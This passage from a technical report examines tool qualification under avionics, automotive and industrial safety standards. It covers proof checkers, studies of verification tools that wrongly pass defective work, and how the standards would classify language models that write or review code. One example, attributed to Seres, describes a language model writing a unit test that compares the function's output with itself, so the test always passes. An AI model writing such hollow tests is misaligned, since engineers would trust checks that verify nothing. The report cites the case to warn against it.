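The team gets better evidence, because a program that applies a fixed list of rules is much easier to test thoroughly than one that searches for proofs by several methods at once. The list is short enough for testers to write valid and invalid uses of every rule. This helps more under criterion 2, when the team wants to use the proof to drop other checks of level A or B software. TQL-4 then calls for detailed requirements and a description of the tool's architecture, which the team could realistically write for 5,300 lines of code.

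The team can also update Kind 2 or its solver without requalifying either, as long as the checker and its rules stay the same. However, the move from CVC4 to cvc5 brought a new set of rule files, so a team that had qualified the checker with the old rules would have had to repeat at least part of the qualification.

### The four concerns of FAQ D.7

DO-330 has an appendix of frequently asked questions, which explain the standard without adding requirements. FAQ D.7 deals with using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Pothon lists its four concerns, which apply to Kind 2 and its checker as follows:

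- The checks must cover every objective that applies to the unqualified tool's output. A certificate can support the claim that the mode logic meets the one-mode requirement, but the team needs other evidence that the requirement itself is right.
- The team must set up and run the qualified tool correctly. If Kind 2 produces no proof of its translation, the LFSC checker still returns the code for success, and the only difference is that it normally prints "success" once instead of three times. A script that looks only at the return code would overlook the missing proof.
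- A single mistake must not affect both tools. If they share a library, for example, one bug could cause an error and also hide it.
- The unqualified tool must not interfere with the qualified one. If Kind 2 could overwrite the checker's rule files, a bug in Kind 2 could make the checker accept an invalid proof.

To address the third concern, the FAQ suggests making the two tools dissimilar by using separate developers, who can work for the same company, or a different technical approach. The LFSC checker takes a different approach from Kind 2, because checking a proof is a different task from finding one. The comparison with JKind depends more on separate developers.

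### Replacing a TQL-1 generator with a TQL-5 verifier

FAQ D.7 has its largest effect on code generators. A generator for level A software needs TQL-1 if nobody verifies its output. Cofer proposed leaving the generator unqualified and qualifying a code verifier at TQL-5 instead. The verifier compares the generated code with the diagram and cannot insert an error, so it falls under criterion 3, for which TQL-5 is sufficient at every software level. The rule does not depend on how the generator works, so it could be an AI system.

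In one design from Pothon's paper on dissimilar tools, a second generator produces its own version of the code from the same diagram, and a comparison program checks the two versions for differences. The team qualifies the second generator and the comparison program together as one verifier. Qualifying the comparison program alone would not be enough, because the two versions may match and both be wrong.

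Specifying the verifier can be harder than specifying a generator. A generator's requirements might specify which code to produce for a certain block in the diagram. The verifier would have to report an error if the code for that block is anything else. It would also have to find code that corresponds to nothing in the diagram, and violations of the coding standard. Even then, comparing code does not show how long the program takes to run or how much memory it uses.

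According to Pothon, teams have used this approach successfully for configuration files and databases, where they can specify the output precisely in advance. For source code generated from design models, they usually need several tools and some manual review. *ASTERIOS Checker* describes a commercial verification tool aimed at this harder case. It is qualified under DO-330 and is used with a system that generates real-time applications with a relatively complex code generator. The tool's developers recommend this strategy for software at the highest certification level.

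Qualifying only the verifier also earns less certification credit than qualifying the generator. If a team qualifies its generator, the tests it runs on the generator may replace some of the tests of the compiled program against the low-level requirements. If the generator is unqualified, those generator tests haven't been done, so the team must test the program itself. If the team relied on the verifier to justify skipping the program tests, criterion 2 would apply, and the verifier would need TQL-4 at levels A and B.

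### A defect in both tools

Suppose the flight guidance team uses this two-generator design, and both generators read the mode diagram with the same library. The library loses any signal that runs from one page of the diagram to another, including the "deactivate" signal from heading to navigation. Both generators leave it out, the two versions of the code match, and the verifier reports no error. A pilot who selects heading while navigation is active will then have two steering modes on.

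Even a small overlap between the generator and the verifier can cause most of the undetected errors. Suppose the first generator mistranslates 1 diagram in 1,000, and the verifier misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors. Then 1 diagram in a million gets through with an error. If a tenth of the generator's errors come from the shared library and the verifier misses all of those, about 1 diagram in 10,000 gets through with an error, which is 100 times as many, and improving the rest of the verifier would make almost no difference.

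The verifier's qualification tests may not reveal the problem. Testers might generate code, alter it and check whether the verifier detects the change, but code from the first generator already lacks the signal, so their reference would be faulty. To reveal the problem, they would need to write the expected code by hand for a diagram with a signal that crosses pages, and they may not think of that case.

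Inspecting both tools for common parts would be more reliable, but TQL-5 doesn't require any data from a tool's developers. FAQ D.7 says that showing independence may take more development data than the tool's level normally requires. A team can therefore use a TQL-5 verifier instead of qualifying the generator at TQL-1 only if it also gathers evidence of independence that the TQL-5 objectives don't require.

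A proof checker is less vulnerable to shared errors. The LFSC checker doesn't repeat Kind 2's search, so a bug in the search won't also be in the checker. But both programs use the same stored version of the model and property, so the translation needs separate evidence.

### Two tools that must agree

A team might accept "true" only when two independent model checkers both report it. On Lawford's literal reading, DO-330 and ISO 26262 would then exempt both tools from qualification, but IEC 61508 would not. In the 2015 talk, Cofer asked whether either tool would need to be qualified and answered "Probably".

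The answers differ partly because the standards set different conditions for qualification. In avionics, the need for qualification depends on whether the team verifies the tool's output. Each of the two model checkers appears to verify the other's output, so on a literal reading neither needs qualification, but this argument is circular because the second tool's agreement counts as verification only if the team has some reason to trust that tool. Pothon avoids this by requiring the team to qualify at least one of the two at TQL-5. For a criterion 3 use, the team then gains no extra credit from the second tool.

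The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 classifies a tool by what it does, so adding a second tool does not change the classification. ISO 26262 gives credit for detecting malfunctions, and a disagreement between the tools would reveal one. Even under ISO 26262, Lawford was cautious about the table checker whose two provers depend on one stored table, suggesting TCL2 with a question mark beside the detection rating.

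Aircraft designers get credit for redundancy in flight software. Under ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems, two dissimilar programs can sometimes be developed to level B where a single program would need level A. Pothon argues that this does not apply to tools. When two flight programs are on board, the system can contain the failure of one. Two model checkers only supply evidence about a single program, so if both miss an error in it, the aircraft carries that error with no second program to contain it.

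### CompCert: a compiler with a proof of its own

Mebsout and Tinelli rejected proving the whole tool correct for Kind 2, but that approach has worked for the C compiler CompCert. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that a compiled program behaves as its source program specifies. The proof covers every program the compiler accepts, so a team does not need a new certificate each time it compiles.

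*CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) is an industrial account written in part by engineers from MTU Friedrichshafen and from AbsInt, which sells the CompCert compiler. It describes an application that was certified under IEC 60880, the nuclear software standard, and whose team had to replace its existing compiler.

In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that its compiler had been qualified for a new multi-function computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft. This was the first time anyone could claim credit under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 for using a compiler on critical avionics software. AbsInt developed the qualification with guidance from Airbus, and the project calls it "a huge effort".

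The credit addresses a problem Airbus had with Caveat, which was how to show that properties proved on source code still hold after compilation. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* explains that CompCert supports this claim even when it optimizes the code. Proofs about the source code can then replace some of the tests used to show that the compiled program meets its low-level requirements.

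The compiler's proof begins with the C source, so it does not protect against a code generator that has already lost the "deactivate" signal. Such a proof also suits a compiler better than most model checkers, because a team can keep one compiler version for years and benefit from the same proof every time it builds the software. Kind 2's developers would have had to revisit a proof of the whole tool when they changed solvers, whereas with certificates they had to update the rules.

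## How often do verification tools pass defective work?

TQL-5 doesn't require measuring a tool's miss rate, but researchers have tested many verification tools and published the faults they found. Most of these studies count bugs in a tool or wrong verdicts on artificial programs, whereas a project would want to know what share of its own defective artifacts the tool will pass.

### A model checker for Simulink

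The most detailed recent evidence concerns Simulink Design Verifier, the model checker that MathWorks sells for Simulink diagrams. In *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, Ishii and colleagues generated 2,168 tiny models, each with a single block. They covered ten types of block, such as sums, switches and delays. A block has many settings, including the type of number it handles and what happens when a result is too large. Testing every combination would take too long, so they chose cases that cover every pair of settings at least once.

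They first gave each block fixed inputs, ran it in the Simulink simulator and asked the model checker to confirm the simulator's output. The R2020b release confirmed it in 94 percent of cases and R2025b in 96 percent. None of the failures was a miss, because the model checker either rejected the model, usually with a message that it doesn't support infinite numbers, or ran out of time.

The second comparison was harder. The researchers replaced many of the fixed inputs with ranges and loosened some of the conditions on the outputs, so that some properties were true and others false. A simulator runs one input at a time, so they used a rival model checker, part of a product from GAIO Technology, as the reference. The two releases of Simulink Design Verifier gave these results:

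| Result | R2020b | R2025b |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the reference | 1,724 | 1,941 |
| Wrongly reported "valid" | 57 | 101 |
| Reported "undecided" | 201 | 22 |
| Ran out of time | 178 | 104 |
| Stopped with an internal error | 8 | 0 |

All the wrong "valid" verdicts occurred because the tool's analysis left out runs in which a calculation produced infinity. A result becomes infinity when it exceeds the largest number that the 64-bit format can hold, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. For example, for a block that adds two inputs that can be that large, the tool reported "valid" for the property that the sum never exceeds the largest finite number, even though some inputs violate it.

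Agreement rose from 80 percent with R2020b to 90 percent with R2025b, but R2025b also produced 44 more misses. Many of its misses were cases in which R2020b had reached no verdict. Reaching no verdict is safer than a miss, because an engineer has to follow up a timeout or an "undecided" result.

The 101 wrong verdicts make up 4.7 percent of the 2,168 cases. The miss rate on this set was higher, because a miss rate excludes the cases where the property was true. On a real project it could be far lower, since aircraft software rarely handles numbers near 10³⁰⁸. The tool also made no errors on the logic blocks, which the flight guidance example would mostly rely on. However, the tests didn't include a 16-bit format that Simulink supports, which overflows at about 65,500.

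The reference has weaknesses too. The rival checker matched the simulator in all 2,168 fixed-input cases, but only after the researchers had repeatedly fixed the checker's bugs. One of the four researchers works for GAIO. The team examined every disagreement by hand, however, which makes it less likely that they attributed an error to the wrong tool. The simulator itself may contain errors, and Ishii and colleagues cite three earlier projects that found 8, 9 and 11 new bugs in Simulink or its code generation.

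### Random testing of other verifiers

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly generated inputs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reviews its use on verification tools. An early example used Csmith, which generates random C programs for testing compilers, to test the analysis platform Frama-C. Developers found and fixed fifty bugs in Frama-C as a result. The tests also exposed bugs in Csmith, which sometimes generated programs whose behavior the C standard doesn't define.

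A fuzzer can easily detect when a tool crashes, but detecting a missed defect requires knowing the correct verdict. One solution is to run several tools on the same program and investigate when their verdicts differ. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) did this with six mature analyzers and tens of thousands of programs, and found soundness or precision problems in four of the analyzers. That result describes the tools as they were in 2018, and the method can't reveal an error that all the tools share.

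Another solution is to build test cases with a known answer. Donaldson and collaborators did this for commercial equivalence checkers, which chip designers use to prove that a hardware design matches a description in a C-like language. Companies rely on these checkers' results to approve designs. The researchers' fuzzer, Equifuzz, generates a complicated description known to be equivalent to a trivial design, for example one that always outputs 5. If the checker reports a difference, it has raised a false alarm. Its counterexample often reveals the value it wrongly computed, say 7, so the researchers then run the checker to try to prove that the description always outputs 7. If the checker reports that the proof succeeded, they have turned the false alarm into a miss, because the description actually outputs 5.

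Equifuzz found several faults of both kinds in major commercial checkers, and the vendors have since fixed them. The trick also shows that the fault behind a false alarm may produce misses on other inputs.

Many fuzzers look mainly for crashes. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) describes errors that one such fuzzer found in VerCors, a program verifier. The compiler for the Rust language is supposed to reject programs with certain memory errors. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (2026) cites an earlier collection of 301 bugs in that compiler. In 22 of them, about 7 percent, the compiler accepted a program it should have rejected. Existing testing tools had found crashes in the compiler but none of these soundness bugs. A clean result from a fuzzer is therefore poor evidence about whether a tool passes defective work, unless the fuzzer could have recognized when that happened.

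Besides bugs, the SMT solvers that many of these verifiers rely on have a weakness Donaldson calls instability. A change that makes no logical difference, such as renaming a variable, can cause a solver to fail on something it previously proved. This has delayed deployments at Amazon Web Services. A lost proof is a safe failure, but a team can't assume a tool will handle a test because it handled a nearly identical one.

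These bug counts don't measure how often the tools pass defective work. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs fuzzing finds depends as much on how reliable the tool already is, including how much it has been fuzzed before, as on how good the tests are. Frama-C, with fifty bugs found and fixed, may well be safer than a tool that nobody has fuzzed.

### NIST's test of tools that claim soundness

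The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a different approach, giving analyzers programs whose bugs it already knows. Its sixth Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE VI) included a special track for tools that claim to be sound. Black, in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, a talk from 2019, lists the conditions for passing:

1. The tool's makers claim that it is sound.
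2. The tool reaches a finding for at least 75 percent of the places where a bug could occur.
3. The tool makes no incorrect findings, since even one disqualifies it.

The test programs came from Juliet 1.3, a public collection of 38,802 synthetic C cases of about 200 lines each. Every case has one function with a planted bug and at least one similar function without it. On the part of the collection that NIST used, Astrée issued a warning for all 18,954 known bugs it was tested on, and Frama-C for all 18,826 (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, *SATE VI Report*, 2023). At least four tools took part, according to Frama-C's *SATE VI Workshop* (2019), but the NIST report has results for only these two.

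Ordinary analyzers, which don't claim soundness, did much worse in the same exposition, although on harder programs. On average they missed 90 percent of the buffer errors in Wireshark, a large program for inspecting network traffic, and 66 percent of those in the database program SQLite.

The perfect scores depend partly on decisions NIST made after seeing the tools' output. The first comparison between a tool's warnings and NIST's list of bugs almost always produced thousands of mismatches. NIST resolved them by correcting the list, allowing for differences in how the tools describe a bug, and leaving out some cases. For example, it left out the cases built around gets(), an unsafe function for reading text, because the library it used with Frama-C didn't model the function correctly. NIST's reasons for these decisions were mostly sensible.

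NIST also never counted the places where a bug could occur, so it couldn't calculate whether the tools met the 75 percent condition. It assumed they did because they had produced thousands of warnings. But a tool that warned about every line wouldn't have missed any bugs either, and its false alarms would not have made it fail the third condition as NIST applied it.

The blog Shape of Code objected to an earlier version of the criteria because Juliet is public, so the easiest way to pass would be to write a program that recognizes Juliet's known bugs. Good evidence suggests that Astrée, at least, did more than this. Its alarms led NIST to thousands of mistakes in the list of known bugs, whereas a program built to reproduce the list would have reproduced the mistakes too.

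These results are out of date because NIST tested 2018 and 2019 versions of the tools. In 2023, NIST still described a seventh exposition as only a possibility.

The exposition also measured how much the tools' misses overlap, which matters when a team relies on one tool to catch what another misses. NIST planted 30 bugs in a Java program called Sakai, each of which let an attacker insert database commands. The tool it calls R missed about a third of them. Tool O caught all but one of the bugs that R missed, and four other tools caught none of those. In the notation of the avionics example, *t* was about 10 percent with O as the second tool and 100 percent with any of the other four. A team using R that chose a second tool only because another company made it could have caught nearly all of the bugs R missed or none of them.

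### Would qualification tests have found these faults?

At least two of the vendors above sell qualification kits: MathWorks for its model checking tools and AbsInt for Astrée. Donaldson doesn't name the commercial equivalence checkers, and NIST identifies the ordinary analyzers only by letter.

Whether tests for TQL-5 would have exposed the Simulink fault depends on who wrote them. Suppose the operational requirements state that the tool must report "false" whenever some permitted input violates the property. A tester who tries ordinary values such as 0, 1 and −10 will see nothing wrong. A more careful tester might try the largest possible number as a fixed input. The tool would display its message about infinite numbers, and the team would probably change the requirements to limit the tool to models that can't produce them.

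The tool misses the defect when very large numbers are combined with a range of inputs. A good tester could write a test for this, since it needs only one block, but TQL-5 doesn't require one. The restriction would help only if engineers had another way to show that their models never overflow.

The faults in the equivalence checkers would probably be harder to find by hand, because they showed up on elaborate designs that no engineer would think to write. However, Donaldson describes the "small scope hypothesis", the idea that a small example is enough to reveal most defects. In two projects on the rules of graphics programming languages, every problem the researchers found appeared in an example of modest size, and much larger examples revealed no more. If verification tools are similar, simple tests could find most of their faults. But those projects searched every example up to a certain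 size, whereas a qualification suite contains only the examples that somebody chose.

In work for the FAA, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) tried to improve the testing of coverage tools, which measure how much of a program its tests have exercised. For *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, they wrote a prototype test suite, ran it on three commercial tools and found anomalies in all three.

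The difficulty came partly from disagreement about what the tools should measure. In the language Ada, for example, a subprogram can end without a written "return" statement. If a tool counts only written statements, a single test may reach 100 percent coverage without taking the path that leads to the unwritten return. Santhanam and colleagues recommended leaving such returns to a stricter measure of coverage. A team that expects the tool to count unwritten returns, but doesn't write that into its operational requirements, could qualify the tool and still overlook an untested path.

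### What a passed test suite supports

Suppose a tool has a miss rate of *p*. If testers give it *n* defective artifacts, chosen independently, the chance that it catches them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the tool catches all of 300 defective artifacts, the upper bound is about 1 percent. If it misses one of the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent. Fixing the tool doesn't bring the bound back to 1 percent, because nobody has yet tested the new version on fresh cases.

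Only defective artifacts count toward this *n*. If a team instead draws 300 artifacts at random from its everyday work and confirms that every verdict was right, it can put a bound of 1 percent on wrong passes per use. But if 20 in every 1,000 artifacts are defective, as in the earlier example, the sample would contain only about 6 defective ones, and catching all 6 is consistent with a miss rate as high as 39 percent. The bound on wrong passes therefore holds only while defective artifacts remain that rare.

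The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the tool's real work. For NIST's Astrée result, with *n* at 18,954, it gives a miss rate below 0.016 percent, or about 1 in 6,300. But Juliet's programs come from templates, so many of its bugs are near copies of one another. If the bugs followed only 500 patterns, and the tool either always or never caught a given pattern, *n* would be 500 and the bound would rise to 0.6 percent. Even that bound would apply only to programs like Juliet's.

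Qualification tests are further from the ideal, because testers choose which defects to plant and write the tests to cover the operational requirements one by one. Delaitre and colleagues found that analyzers caught planted bugs and programmers' accidental bugs at different rates in every program they examined. They concluded that the planted bugs needed to be more realistic.

The result of running a vendor's kit is also largely known in advance, because a vendor is unlikely to sell a kit whose tests its own tool fails. Similarly, the rival checker's 2,168 correct results in the Simulink study would suggest an error rate below 0.14 percent, but the researchers had kept fixing the checker until it passed those same cases.

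A passed suite is still evidence that this version of the tool, on the project's computers and with its settings, gives the right answer in the listed cases. Running the suite can also reveal a faulty installation, a wrong setting or a feature that doesn't work at all.

Hand-picked tests can also be better than random ones at finding faults. A random sample of real Simulink models might never contain a number near 10³⁰⁸, but the researchers deliberately tested extreme values and exposed the fault 101 times. Because such values may be rare in real models, those 101 cases are a poor guide to how often the fault would affect a project.

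A team could get a realistic estimate of how often a tool passes defective work by picking past defects at random from its own records, restoring the artifacts as they were before the fix, and running the tool on them. NIST did something similar when it collected known Wireshark bugs from public records. The estimate would probably still be too favorable to the tool, since the records contain only defects that somebody found.

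### Does qualification lower the miss rate?

None of these studies compares qualified tools with unqualified ones, or the same tool before and after qualification, so they can't show whether qualification makes tools miss fewer defects. Such a comparison would need a hidden set of realistic defects and the cooperation of several vendors.

The indirect evidence is mildly encouraging. Testing finds faults in these tools, and developers usually fix them. Several toolmakers told NIST that they had used its feedback to improve their products, and Alt-Ergo's developers improved some of their code while preparing the solver's qualification package. It is unclear how much TQL-5 contributes to such improvements, because a team can meet TQL-5's objectives with tests that the tool has always passed.

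Qualification may do more to prevent misuse. NIST's staff needed three or four full days, with help from the toolmakers, to get the analyzers to report the errors they were interested in. They had to specify settings such as whether an ordinary integer is 32 or 64 bits on the target computer, and even a sound analyzer can miss defects if one is wrong. TQL-5 requires the team to test the tool in its own environment and record the configuration, which should catch some of these mistakes even if it never reveals a bug in the analyzer.

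Practitioners can reply that experience in service matters more than test suites, as Pothon argued about "diff". Donaldson, who has spent years looking for bugs in verification tools, is "not fully sold" on how dangerous those bugs are. A fault in a tool does harm only if the project's software contains a defect that triggers it and every later check also misses that defect.

But users may never notice when a tool misses a defect. The fault with infinite numbers was in both R2020b and R2025b, so five years of use had not led to a fix, though MathWorks may regard it as a known limit of the tool.

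Vendors' lists of known problems provide some of the missing evidence, and a team seeking TQL-5 has to analyze them. According to Ishii and colleagues, the release notes for almost every version of Simulink Design Verifier list fixes for bugs that could lead to incorrect results. A version that a team has just qualified therefore probably contains a bug of this kind that a later release will fix.

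## How do present standards treat AI-generated artifacts?

The qualification rules classify a tool by the effects its errors could have and by whether anyone checks its output. Neither criterion depends on how the tool works internally, so the rules apply to a large language model (a program trained on text that can write prose and code) as they do to a compiler. However, the rules are older than these models, since EASA's guidance recognizes the 2011 editions of DO-178C and DO-330.

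### A language model that writes flight code

Suppose the flight guidance team uses a language model to generate source code for the level A mode logic from its mode diagram. If the team doesn't review the code against the diagram, the model falls under criterion 1, like any other code generator, and needs TQL-1.

Even for level D software, the model would need qualification at TQL-4, so using AI code without review would always require evidence that normally only the model's developer could supply.

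Companies that work with these standards doubt that anyone can supply it. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs", and Qt's *AI Productivity without Certification Risk* states that current generative AI models cannot meet the requirements. Both sources have a commercial interest, since Seres works for Astra Labs, which offers a system for tracking and checking AI-assisted engineering work, and Qt sells Axivion, a code checker that contains no AI. Their conclusion is probably still right, for three reasons of unequal weight.

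The most serious problem is that nobody has written down what a language model is supposed to do. The developers of an ordinary code generator can specify the code for each kind of block in a diagram, then design and test the generator against that specification. A language model's behavior comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the output resembles the examples. In slides on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard for machine learning, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee describes the design of such models as "not directly understandable by humans" and not directly traceable to functional needs. The committee was concerned with models that run on an aircraft, but models that run in an office have the same properties.

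The second reason is that the output varies. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce two different programs. A team that runs its own copy of a model can fix these random choices, as it might for a model checker, and should then get the same code each time if the hardware and settings stay the same. That would meet the avionics definition of determinism. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of that committee, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, which is therefore too sweeping for tool qualification. However, the avionics definition doesn't cover rewording, and a model may write quite a different program when an engineer rewords the request slightly.

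Finally, qualification covers one exact version of a tool, and companies that offer language models online replace them often. A team could avoid this by downloading a model and freezing it for the life of the project, as aircraft programs already do with compilers. The team would lose later improvements but have a fixed tool to test. Freezing the model and its random choices would make its errors repeatable but no less frequent, and the model would still lack a specification.

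### Code that engineers verify in full

The model needs no qualification at any software level if engineers review and test all the code it writes as they would a programmer's. A qualified verifier can take over some of these checks, since a verifier qualified at TQL-5 may replace a generator qualified at TQL-1. All confidence in the code must come from the reviewers and the verification tools, because the team has no evidence about the model.

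In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed the same principle for AI-based tools throughout aviation. A tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organization relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper is for discussion and does not bind applicants, but it suggests that EASA does not want a ban on AI tools or a separate rule for them.

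DO-178C's requirement for independent verification could be hard to apply to AI-generated code. For many objectives at the highest software levels, someone other than the developer must do the verification. If an engineer asks a model for code, reads the result and corrects it, the engineer could be seen as the code's developer or as its first reviewer. If the engineer counts as the reviewer, one person and a model could do work that used to take two people. A cautious team would treat the engineer as the developer and have a colleague do the review.

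The exemption also means that some useful information may go unrecorded. DO-330 requires a team to analyze a tool's known problems at every TQL, but an unqualified generator has no TQL, so the requirement does not apply. If users discovered that a model tends to confuse degrees with radians, a team that had used it would want to recheck every function the model wrote, but the three criteria do not require a record of which functions those are. Seres recommends keeping such a record for all AI-generated artifacts, along with the status of each review, and declaring the use of language models in the project's assurance plan. Astra Labs sells software that would keep these records, but a team could also do much of this with labels in its existing change-tracking system.

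### The same model under the automotive and industrial standards

Under ISO 26262, a language model that writes vehicle code has tool impact TI2, because it can introduce a fault. If engineers review and test the code thoroughly enough to be highly confident of catching the model's errors, the use is TD1 and therefore TCL1, which requires no qualification. If nobody checks the code, the use is TCL3. At ASIL D, the team would then need to justify using one or more of the four qualification methods. The two highly recommended methods both assume a specification, since the team must either validate the tool against one or show that the developer built it to a safety standard.

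The standards disagree most about code that a team tests but does not review. In avionics, a language model that generates such code would still need TQL-1. In a car project, it could be classified as TCL1 if the tests were highly likely to reveal its errors. That classification would be harder to justify for a language model than for a compiler, because the team must first list the ways the tool could fail. A compiler's failures mostly concern the translation of individual instructions, while a language model could leave out a signal, add a feature nobody asked for, or implement a sensible rule that differs from the one in the requirements.

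IEC 61508 puts a model that generates code in class T3 because its output contributes to the executable program. The model stays in T3 even if engineers verify every line, though their checks can count among the measures the standard requires against the tool's failures. The draft third edition would give credit for those checks. At the highest impact, the model would need TUS-4 if nobody detects its errors, but only TUS-1 if engineers detect them directly in the generated code. It is hard to say what the module tests expected at TUS-4 would be for a neural network.

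The table applies the rules to the most critical software in each industry:

| Use of the AI system | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 (2010) | IEC 61508 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code that nobody reviews or tests | TQL-1 | TCL3 | T3 | TUS-4 |
| Writes code that engineers test but do not review | TQL-1 | TCL1 to TCL3 | T3 | TUS-3 |
| Writes code that engineers review and test in full | none | TCL1 | T3 | TUS-1 |
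| Reviews code in place of an engineer, with tests kept | TQL-5 | TCL1 to TCL3 | T2 | TUS-2 |
| Reviews code, and the team also drops the tests | TQL-4 | TCL3 | T2 | TUS-3 |

### AI that reviews or tests

An AI system that reads code and reports problems is a verification tool. If it replaces only the review, it falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. Qualifying an AI reviewer therefore looks far easier on paper than qualifying an AI programmer. TQL-5 requires no data from the tool's developer, so it does not matter that nobody can explain the model's internal design.

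The difficulty is in writing the Tool Operational Requirements. If the team requires the model to report every place where the code departs from the low-level requirements, the model fails the test by missing a single planted defect, and a good set of tests would probably contain one that it misses. The team could narrow the requirement to a single type of defect that the model caught in every test, such as a missing "deactivate" signal. But a narrower requirement means the tool replaces less of the human review, and a static analyzer would detect many simple defects with better evidence.

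A third possibility is to require the model to catch, say, 95 percent of defects. This would describe the model more accurately. The principle of equivalent confidence also gives this requirement some support, because the engineers the model replaces miss some defects too. But the team would need to measure how often the model and its own reviewers miss defects typical of the project, and TQL-5 requires neither measurement. The team would be asking the regulator to accept a kind of argument that the objectives were not designed for.

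Relying on the reviewer for anything more brings back the problem of the missing specification. If the team uses the model's approval to drop tests of level A or B software, criterion 2 applies, and TQL-4 requires a full description of the tool's behavior. If the model also corrects the code, it becomes a generator, and the team must either verify its edits or qualify the model under criterion 1.

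A team might also want one AI system to verify code written by another, so that nobody has to read it. The reviewing system would need qualification, and FAQ D.7 adds the condition that a single mistake must not affect both tools. That condition would be hard to meet if the same model did both jobs. If the model misreads an arrow in the mode diagram when it writes the code, it may well make the same mistake when it checks the code against the diagram.

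AI systems that write tests also fall under criterion 3, because the tests are not part of the airborne software. Seres shows how such a test can be worthless. An engineer asks a language model for a unit test of a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The model's test calls the function with a reading of 1,000, then gets the expected answer by calling the function again with the same reading. The two results always match, so the test passes even if the temperature is wrong. A coverage tool would still count the function as exercised. An engineer who reviewed the test would quickly see the problem, but if nobody reviews the tests, the test generator needs qualification.

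Some uses of AI that look like assistance are actually verification. According to Qt's page, AI tools that help developers understand Axivion's findings are outside the scope of tool qualification. That is correct if an engineer reads the explanation and then examines the code. But if the engineer dismisses a warning because the AI system described it as harmless, the system has in effect done the analysis, and its error can let a defect through.

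The same problem can arise with summaries. *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development* (Kirilenko, 2025) describes a language model that condenses a 50,000-line static analysis report into 10 prioritized patterns in 45 seconds. This helps engineers decide where to start. But if they never look at the rest of the report, the model's summary determines which warnings they see. The team would then be relying on the model as well as the analyzer, even if it had qualified only the analyzer.

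How much an AI system's omissions matter also depends on the purpose of the work. NASA (2026) described an assessment that used generative AI to pull every hazard with a software element from a database covering several programs, including Orion and the SLS rocket, to see which types of hazard recur. If the AI system overlooked a few entries, the pattern would hardly change. But if a project used the same method to show that its own list of hazards was complete, a single omission could leave a hazard with no safeguard.

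### Official texts on AI inside the product

Most official work on AI deals with systems that operate in the vehicle or aircraft, such as a neural network that recognizes pedestrians. For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its scope excludes "specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods". It has a clause on confidence in tools, but according to ISO's preview, the clause covers the frameworks and software that engineers use to develop AI models. A team can consult it about the program that trains its pedestrian detector, but has to use the general tool rules of ISO 26262 for a language model that writes the braking code. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

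In aviation, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States) was still a draft in late October 2026, with publication planned for the end of the year. According to the committee's slides from August 2025, the first issue covers only models that learned from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it limits them to level C or below. Under this draft, no machine learning model could perform the level A mode logic, but a language model could write the ordinary program that performs it, as long as the team verified the program under DO-178C.

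The committee's reasoning explains the difference. Its slides describe conventional software as "design done by humans for humans", which people can explain and audit and whose source code they can trace to requirements. A neural network has none of these properties, so the committee wrote new rules for it. Humans don't design the code a language model generates, but they can read, trace and test it, which is what the existing verification objectives require.

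EASA's program has the same emphasis. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with generative AI to follow in a later extension. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on a new issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with little or no human involvement.

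In the United States, the FAA divides its roadmap for AI into the safety of AI and the use of AI for safety. Ordinary flight software written by an AI system does not fit neatly under either heading. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) set interim policy for the agency's own employees and contractors, not for aircraft manufacturers, and had a cancellation date of March 23, 2026.

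NASA's software engineering handbook is more restrictive. It recommends that, until the agency's policy develops further, projects limit AI to non-safety-critical applications unless they have, among other things, a documented AI safety case. The passage is mainly about AI in NASA's software systems and decisions. If "AI use" also includes writing code, NASA would expect more than the verification DO-178C requires.

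### Official texts on AI that builds the product

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers the use of AI in development. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report states that mature safety standards do not yet deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It then gives an example classification scheme with two scales.

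The first scale is the usage level. Levels A1 and A2 are for AI in the safety-related system itself, and C and D are for AI outside the safety function. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development, for instance as an offline support tool. B1 applies if the function they develop with it can make automated decisions, and B2 applies otherwise. The mode logic automatically selects the active steering mode, so a language model that wrote it would probably be at B1. ISO/PAS 8800 corresponds only to levels A1, A2 and C, which fits its exclusion of AI tools.

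The second scale concerns the technology:

- Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing safety standards.
- Class II technology cannot fully meet those standards, but additional methods, such as further verification, can make up the difference.
- Class III technology cannot meet them, and no known methods make up the difference.

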